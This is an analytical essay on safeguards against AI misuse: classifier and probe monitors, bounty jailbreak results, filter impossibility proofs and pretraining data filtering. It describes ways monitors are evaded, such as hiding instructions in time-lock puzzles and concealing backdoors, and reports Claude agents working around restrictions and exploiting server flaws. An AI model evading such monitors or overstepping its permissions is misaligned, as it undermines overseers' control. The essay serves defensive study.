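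Combining several weak signals can identify an attacker more reliably than a single score. Suppose, in another invented example, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only dangerous requests, and that the filter has the same error rates as before. After one alarm, the chance that the account is the attacker's is about 1%. After alarms on two requests from that account, it is about 91%, provided the filter's mistakes are independent. In practice they often aren't. For example, a toxicologist whose work sets off the filter once will probably set it off again.

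To combine signals, a provider has to keep some record of past requests, but many business customers had insisted on zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep customer data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. Banks and other regulated firms accepted the security argument but often found the policy difficult to work with.

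OpenAI took a different approach in August 2026, when it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents the system as a way to strengthen safeguards across interactions without giving up zero data retention. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

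Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can now store them in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. The cloud company operates Anthropic's software, which runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. The scans look for stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

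When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't open the related data. The customer receives a record that Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which is unrelated to the structured safety arguments of the same name. Help Net Security reports that these records contain neither prompts nor responses. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored logs are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. This protects privacy, but it may make it harder for the customer to tell a real attack from a false alarm unless it keeps its own logs. If attacks are as rare as in the invented examples, most of the work of checking alerts will be clearing false alarms.

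The scans happen after the model has answered, so they can stop an attack partway through but can't prevent its first steps. An attacker could also spread the work over more than 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic had not said how long a period its software analyses at once. Storing each customer's data separately presumably also makes it harder to connect the parts of an attack that uses keys stolen from two customers. Anthropic's announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the monitoring works.

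### What the impossibility theorems prove

Computer scientists have proved that certain kinds of perfect input and output filters cannot exist. How much these proofs matter in practice depends heavily on their assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no general procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the input-output behaviour of every program. It follows that no input or output filter meant to block programs according to what they do can be right about all of them. They accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. It also rules out only a filter that never makes a mistake, and antivirus software is useful despite the same limit.

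The paper's other theorem concerns output filters and holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user specifies, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. The filter has access only to the output and has no information about which codes the user knows.

Such a filter must forbid every output or allow every output. If it forbids some text, there is a code that turns that text into an allowed output, such as a sentence about the weather. The filter can't rule out that the user knows the code, so it has to forbid the sentence about the weather too. The same argument applies to every other allowed output.

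The proof assumes that a filter must block any request that could have a hidden meaning, but a practical filter can estimate how likely one is. The user also has to tell the model which code to use. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover a system that examines inputs and outputs together. Sharma and colleagues built such a system and trained its input classifier to block requests to set up coded communication.

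The paper's argument about composition is harder to answer. If a harmful program consists of harmless parts, a user can ask for each part in a separate conversation and assemble them, and a filter that checks one text at a time finds nothing to block. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together. The argument therefore matters most for people who already have considerable expertise, and less for the novices whom many weapons safeguards are meant to stop.

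Ball and colleagues reach their result through cryptography. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the main model and has no access to its internals. They also assume that innocent requests vary widely and that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve.

The best-known puzzle starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes:

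*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

With *n* = 77, *r* = 3 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give the answer 4. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, with 4, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 3^4 = 81 by 77 then leaves a remainder of 4, the same answer. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to find them from *n*, and anyone without them apparently has to do all the squarings in sequence.

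In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. The locked instruction looks like random digits, and the attacker uses those digits in place of the random choices that would normally generate an innocent request, so the result reads like any other innocent request. A main model of the right kind can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the main model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell that the request contains a puzzle.

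Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of innocent requests, there is some model that a fast filter can't protect. They don't prove this for every model, and they concede that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they point out that flaws which looked contrived have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. These thefts are a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but they don't show that existing models have the flaw.

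Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. However, it assumes that harm depends on a measure that neither the filter nor the model can access, and that may take far longer to compute than either can run. This assumption could fit a plan whose bad effects emerge years later, but it fits a recipe for a known poison much less well. They also say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

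*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, puts more weight on the difference in computing power between the filter and the model. Most filters are much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter adds delay and cost. The paper concludes that external filters cannot achieve safety. The theorems support this if "safety" means a guarantee that holds for every possible model. A developer guarding one particular model has options that the proofs exclude, such as giving the filter more computation or using probes to examine what the model is doing with a request.

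Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, since people in that field routinely manage risks they can't eliminate. They suggest monitoring users and controlling which people and programs can reach sensitive tools and data. They also describe a much stricter filter that accepts only pre-approved requests and answers. A provider could in principle check every approved combination, but there may be far too many, and the model would be little more than a large lookup table.

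## Output filtering: checking what the model writes

An output filter checks the model's answer, so it can catch harm that the request didn't reveal. The main difficulty is timing, because checking only the complete answer makes the user wait, and checking sooner means classifying unfinished text.

### Three ways to check an answer

The simplest output filter lets the model finish, scores the complete answer and then releases or withholds it. No part of the answer reaches the user before the check is done, and a dangerous detail in the last line counts as much as one in the first. But the user has to wait for the whole answer. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that the average answer was about 607 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At 60 tokens a second, a model would take about ten seconds to write an answer of that length, and the check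 would add to the wait.

A streaming filter scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. The first words appear almost immediately, which matters for chatbots and coding assistants. But the filter has to decide without knowing how the answer ends, and it can't take back anything the user has already read.

Both kinds can miss an answer that is harmful only in the context of the request, such as "Yes, but keep it below 40 degrees". An exchange classifier reads the request first, then takes it into account when scoring the answer in batches of tokens. It needn't add much more delay than a streaming filter, because it can process the request once and reuse the result.

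### Predicting harm from half an answer

For their 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues trained a streaming classifier that reads only the answer. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The training examples carry one label per answer, so the training adds up the classifier's errors at every point along the way:

Loss = λ × (text-prediction loss) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p_t*)

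*y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p_t* is the estimate after *t* tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The first term helps the classifier retain its ability to predict ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of that term.

In use, a single score above the threshold ends the answer, so the highest score so far is what matters. Training on the highest score from the start can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then gets corrected. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

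*p_t* = (1 − ω) × (score at token *t*) + ω × (highest score up to token *t*)

They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

To test whether the classifier stopped answers early enough, researchers ran the system on 10,000 outputs from attacks. It blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases some harmful information had already got out. During human testing, an error in the code that was supposed to stop the stream caused a worse leak. It let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output, and one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

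### The 2025 study

The human testing and the best-known figures from the 2025 study belong to different versions of the system.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, which combined an input classifier with the streaming output classifier. About 183 of them were active. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

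None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. On a sample of prompts from this testing, adding the output classifier to the input classifier cut the success rate from 2% to 0.5%. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too many refusals for a commercial product.

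A later version, limited to chemical weapons, was practical to run. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though Sharma and colleagues note that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, then four participants got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. The conditions favoured the attackers. Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, and participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following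 the instructions.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the original test had aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works on some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because their main concern is novices, who would need correct help at nearly every step of a long process.

They illustrate this with a simple model of a 50-step process in which every step has to succeed. With an unguarded model, each step has a 0.95 chance of success. With the guarded model, the attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success falls to 0.5. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of finishing all 50 steps falls from about 8% (0.95^50) to about two in a million (0.77^50).

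The calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step and that the steps are independent. An attacker who can ask again after a failure would do much better. Willison's objection also applies more strongly to attackers with some expertise, who may need help with only one or two steps.

### Judging the request and the answer together

In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing of the old design had revealed two classes of attack, both of which exploited its use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer.

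These attacks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker therefore gets worse help than an ordinary user. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that lowers the score even less.

The 2026 study replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This took no special training, because the existing type of input classifier worked well when it also read the answer. The study then compared the two designs in another bounty program, this time with eight weapons questions. It defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

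Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, and they took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the old design because it read the answers with a fairly large model instead of a smaller one.

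These counts are very small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old design, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and we would see two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The better reason to believe in the improvement is that the exchange classifier reads both sides of a conversation, so it has more information to work with.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

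Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. A cascade checks everything with a classifier that uses less compute and sends only what it flags to a more accurate one.

In the 2026 study, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

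1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for about 77% of this because it processes every exchange. The saving disappears if the first stage escalates more than two thirds of the traffic.

The complete cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model alone gave a threefold reduction, so using two stages contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple calculation predicts.

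A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user's answer, so the developer can set a low threshold there. Because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, Anthropic's researchers set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal tests.

Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. In an abstract listed by the ICLR machine-learning conference, the researchers called the cascade a production-grade defence and cited the lack of a fully successful attack as evidence of protection.

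However, according to a footnote in the full paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty program, with a top prize of $35,000, had not exposed a weakness that more skilled people could find. The paper doesn't identify these experts. It thanks the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system, but it reports no separate results from them.

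### Reading the model's internal activations

The first stage can be cheaper still if it reuses work that the main model has already done. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

*z_t* = *w* · *ψ_t* + *b*

*p_t* = σ(*z_t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z_t*))

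Here *ψ_t* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is a list of learned weights, and *b* is a learned constant. The score *z_t*, called a logit, is zero when the probe's estimated probability of harm is 50%, and it rises as that probability rises.

A single odd token can produce a very high score, and in a streaming system that would be enough to end a harmless answer. During training, the 2026 study therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

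*z̄_t* = (*z_t* + *z_(t−1)* + … + *z_(t−15)*) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%, so sustained signs of harm still produce a high probability. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

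The study also changed how much each token counts in training. Suppose two answers share a harmless introduction and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the introduction, because half of the examples that start this way are labelled harmful. The researchers instead weighted each token in proportion to e^(*z̄_t*). Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so its score can stay low until the harmful content begins. A high score on a harmless answer is penalised heavily. The probe did best with both the smoothing and the weighting, and worst with neither.

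Probes take very little compute. According to the study, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as its second, though it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, which makes them less likely to miss the same attack.

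Anthropic says that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but testing the probe on a fixed set of old attacks can't show what happens when attackers adapt to it.

### The final 2026 system

The final system runs a probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. For those, it combines the two scores:

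*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Throughout December 2025, the researchers ran it as a shadow deployment, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Red-teamers then spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts to bypass it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

The table compares the four systems. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals calculated from the counts, assuming the attempts were independent.

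| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Computation (old design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

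All four ranges overlap. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. The results are fair evidence that the new approach is better, but hardly any evidence for ranking the newer three. The tests also changed, because the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards for universal attacks before testing the cascade.

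The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the first study. But in the newer paper's comparison, a rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both the exchange classifier and the cascade refused less than the final system.

The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

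The final system may well be stronger, but the absence of a universal jailbreak in this test is limited evidence of that. The bounty program for the cascade was the same kind of test and didn't produce one either, but experts outside the program did.

### Monitors in use in late 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using filters to separate one product from another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security software, describes the cybersecurity safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 5, as a probe on all traffic followed by a trained classifier, the same basic design as in the January study.

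These filters cover far more ordinary work than the weapons classifiers did, and they trigger more often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average when the model came out in June. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that three weeks after the release, the company added a classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That result is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques nobody has reported yet.

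Over the following months, Anthropic tried to reduce false alarms without making the filters weaker:

- **Opus 5.** The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that classifiers triggered on 5% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, down from 42%, with little change in measured robustness.
- **Fable 5.1.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, dated 1 September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, the company still chose a wider safety margin, which blocks some harmless work.
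- **Opus 5.5.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, dated 22 September, also describes a temporarily wider margin, with safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's.
- **Fable 5.2.** Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

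Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. AISI and other outside groups tested the underlying model before release, but the claim about the safeguards is Anthropic's own. The two September system cards report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. As the cascade showed, such a result depends heavily on who looked for jailbreaks and how hard they tried.

The filters may also have more to catch than before, because they must handle the malicious requests that the model doesn't refuse. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, the model refused such requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

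*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which prompts Claude to assess each conversation right after its reply has gone out. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more tokens.

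On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. It doesn't block anything (BusinessToday, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*), and it may miss people who try to evade it.

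### When the model conceals the harm

The attackers in all these bounty programs wanted readable instructions on a recognisable subject. That helps a filter, because the answer has to make sense to the person who receives it. A misaligned model that hides a backdoor in an innocent user's program doesn't have this constraint, because the user doesn't have to understand the backdoor or even notice it. Reading the user's request doesn't help the exchange classifier in this case, because the request is harmless.

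Training a filter for this is also harder. A developer can list restricted chemicals and generate thousands of conversations about them, but it is much less clear how to list the ways a model might sabotage a program. The 2025 study suggests that written rules could cover misaligned models too, though both studies tested only questions about weapons.

In principle, probes look more promising than text classifiers here. If a model's activations differ when it is hiding something, a probe might detect the difference even when the text looks innocent. But the probe in the 2026 study was trained on conversations about weapons, and we can't tell from the results whether it would respond to a model concealing its own plan.

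Self-assessment is particularly weak against this danger. Zhang and colleagues built it to detect misuse by people, where the model has no obvious reason to lie. A model with a hidden aim would have a strong reason to report that the conversation was fine, and the check would depend on the same dispositions that had already failed. Anthropic uses other checks on its own staff's work with its models, including automated offline monitoring and classifiers that can block actions (*Risk Report*, 2026).

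It is also hard to measure how well any of these monitors would work. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model concealed harm only when it believed nobody was testing it, developers would have few examples to test their filters on.

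### When the output is code or an action

Code is hard to filter even when the model is honest, because defenders and attackers often need the same code. Anthropic's rule for Opus 5 uses the form of the software as a rough guide to the user's purpose. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers usually have for their own products, but the filters block the same search in compiled programs, because the person searching those is more likely to be an attacker. As thezvi points out, this gives an advantage to companies that publish only compiled programs. It also hinders defenders who have to check software they bought.

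The effect of code also depends on where it runs. A command that clears a folder of temporary files on one machine could delete a customer database on another, and a filter that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

A model can take an unwanted action without writing any suspicious text. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. Agents routinely fill in forms, so a classifier looking for dangerous content could easily have let the submission through.

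Streaming is of little use for agent actions such as submitting a form, which can't be done in part. The system has to hold the complete action and check it before letting it proceed, much as the simplest filter holds a finished answer. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one job, so the delays add up. If each check took half a second, 200 actions would add 100 seconds. Checking afterwards avoids the delay but can't stop the form from being submitted.

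Even a filter with plenty of time may lack the information it needs. Whether the agent should submit the form depends on whether the website is real or part of a test and on what the user authorised, and the model's output may not include either fact.

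## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers filter the data before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text. They must find the harmful documents among hundreds of millions of others, but if the filtering works, nobody has to spot a harmful request or answer later.

### From a pile of documents to a tested model

Developers first define the domain they want to exclude, often by collecting one set of example texts the model should not learn from and another set on neighbouring subjects that it should learn from.

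The developer then screens every document with a check that takes very little computation, such as a keyword list. Documents that pass go straight into the training set, and the rest go to a classifier that scores each one. This saves computation in the same way as a cascade of output filters. The classifier's threshold can be much lower than in a chatbot, because a false alarm removes only one document from the training set instead of denying a user an answer.

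Next the developer either removes the flagged documents or replaces only the offending words with a placeholder. A developer who removes documents usually adds other text so that the model still trains on the same amount. After training, the developer compares the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, testing both on the target knowledge and on what the filtered model should still be able to do. Without this comparison, a low score on the target knowledge might only mean that the model is weak overall.

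### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI followed this procedure with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is related to biological weapons but harmless enough to study openly. Their examples came from 24,453 papers on the subject collected by the makers of WMDP-Bio, a public test of such knowledge.

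A language model read 15,231 of these papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in general text. After a second round of checking, 6,178 terms remained, including harmless ones such as "bioinformatics". The first screen flagged any document containing two or more terms from the list. On test documents that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents.

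The second stage was a small classifier trained on about 198,000 documents. The researchers had some of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge outside scientific journals. It processed only about 8% of the pretraining documents, because the keyword list had cleared the rest. Building and running both stages took 2.62 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10^22 used to train the model.

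Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with a larger share of science. The strong filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, about 8% of documents in the first phase and 9% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless and removed about 5% of documents.

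A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also used a version in which the model evaluates each option separately, and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

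| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat proxy, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When each answer option was scored separately, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. In multiple choice it still beat chance, though by less than the unfiltered model, perhaps because a model can rule out bad options without knowing the right one. General ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes mostly from one reading comprehension test, so it is little evidence that filtering makes models better.

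Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps, while the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long. The filtered models also still lacked the knowledge after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content.

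As the paper acknowledges, 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable data.

### Anthropic's experiment

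*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), published in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching the names of dangerous substances to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply written rules. Sonnet did best on the test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team used a much smaller classifier that did almost as well. This classifier was trained in the same way as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

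Filtering reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it measures the loss against the model's lead over random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

By the same measure, the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% and 50% of the lead on multiple-choice questions. In Anthropic's tests, performance on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, and neither did performance on chemistry and biology at the chosen threshold.

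Kyle O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, described the two studies' results as similar in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. The results do point in the same direction, and the agreement is more convincing because the two teams used different data and classifiers. But Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so filtering could not lower its score much. Chen and colleagues also left open how well the filtered model would resist further training.

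### Evidence from 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared dropping whole documents with removing individual tokens. Under token filtering, a travel article with one paragraph about malaria would lose only the medical words. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to biology.

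The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts were a type of bacteria.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, after removing viral proteins from the training data. They also cite a 2026 study that found it in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the unfiltered models improved on the target subject faster than the filtered ones, so the gap widened, even though larger models might have been expected to make better use of whatever the filter missed.

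The results on durability are less encouraging than those on effectiveness before an attack. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest protein model, which has 3 billion parameters, for at most about $80.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. After document filtering, the model needed further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They then added one step after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the amount of medical text needed to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as much. After a longer attack, however, the model was no worse at medical questions than one with token filtering alone.

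These numbers look very different from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies measured recovery differently. A small model can probably get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, which wouldn't be enough to answer specialist questions about viruses. None of the figures is a general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training to recover, as a share of their pretraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

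### Documents the screen misses

Even 98% recall leaves a lot of text on the target subject in a large collection. The main collection in *Deep Ignorance* held about 410 million documents. If one in a thousand had been about the target subject, the keyword list would have missed around 8,200 of them. The collection was in English, and a developer training on many languages would need a screen that works in all of them.

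Models can learn from surprisingly little text. Rathi and Radford note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Removing a capability completely may therefore require a filter that catches nearly all the relevant text, as Siddiqui and colleagues argue, but the experiments suggest that a less thorough filter can still remove much of the capability. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could be effective if they lowered its threshold, which removed more harmless text, and did enough pretraining to make up for the loss.

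A developer may also misjudge how well the screen works. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on examples written by language models. Sonnet scored best on these examples. But when they added it as a second step after the smaller classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. The team could not see this problem in the classifier scores and discovered it only by training a model.

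### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A filtered model can still use information it is given in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and written with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models saw each question with and without the abstract, and they did well when they had it.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering made models less likely to answer correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer. The two safeguards together also held up better than filtering alone against some attacks through prompts or the model's internal activations. But no model withstood an attack that combined further training on the subject with access to the abstracts.

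The paper suggests that letting a model search adds little danger, since a person who can give it a search tool could search for the same material directly. I doubt this is true in general, because a novice may find the material but not understand it, and would then benefit from a model that explains it.

The open-book test can't resolve this question because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It measured whether a model could look up an answer, which is much easier than helping someone use that answer.

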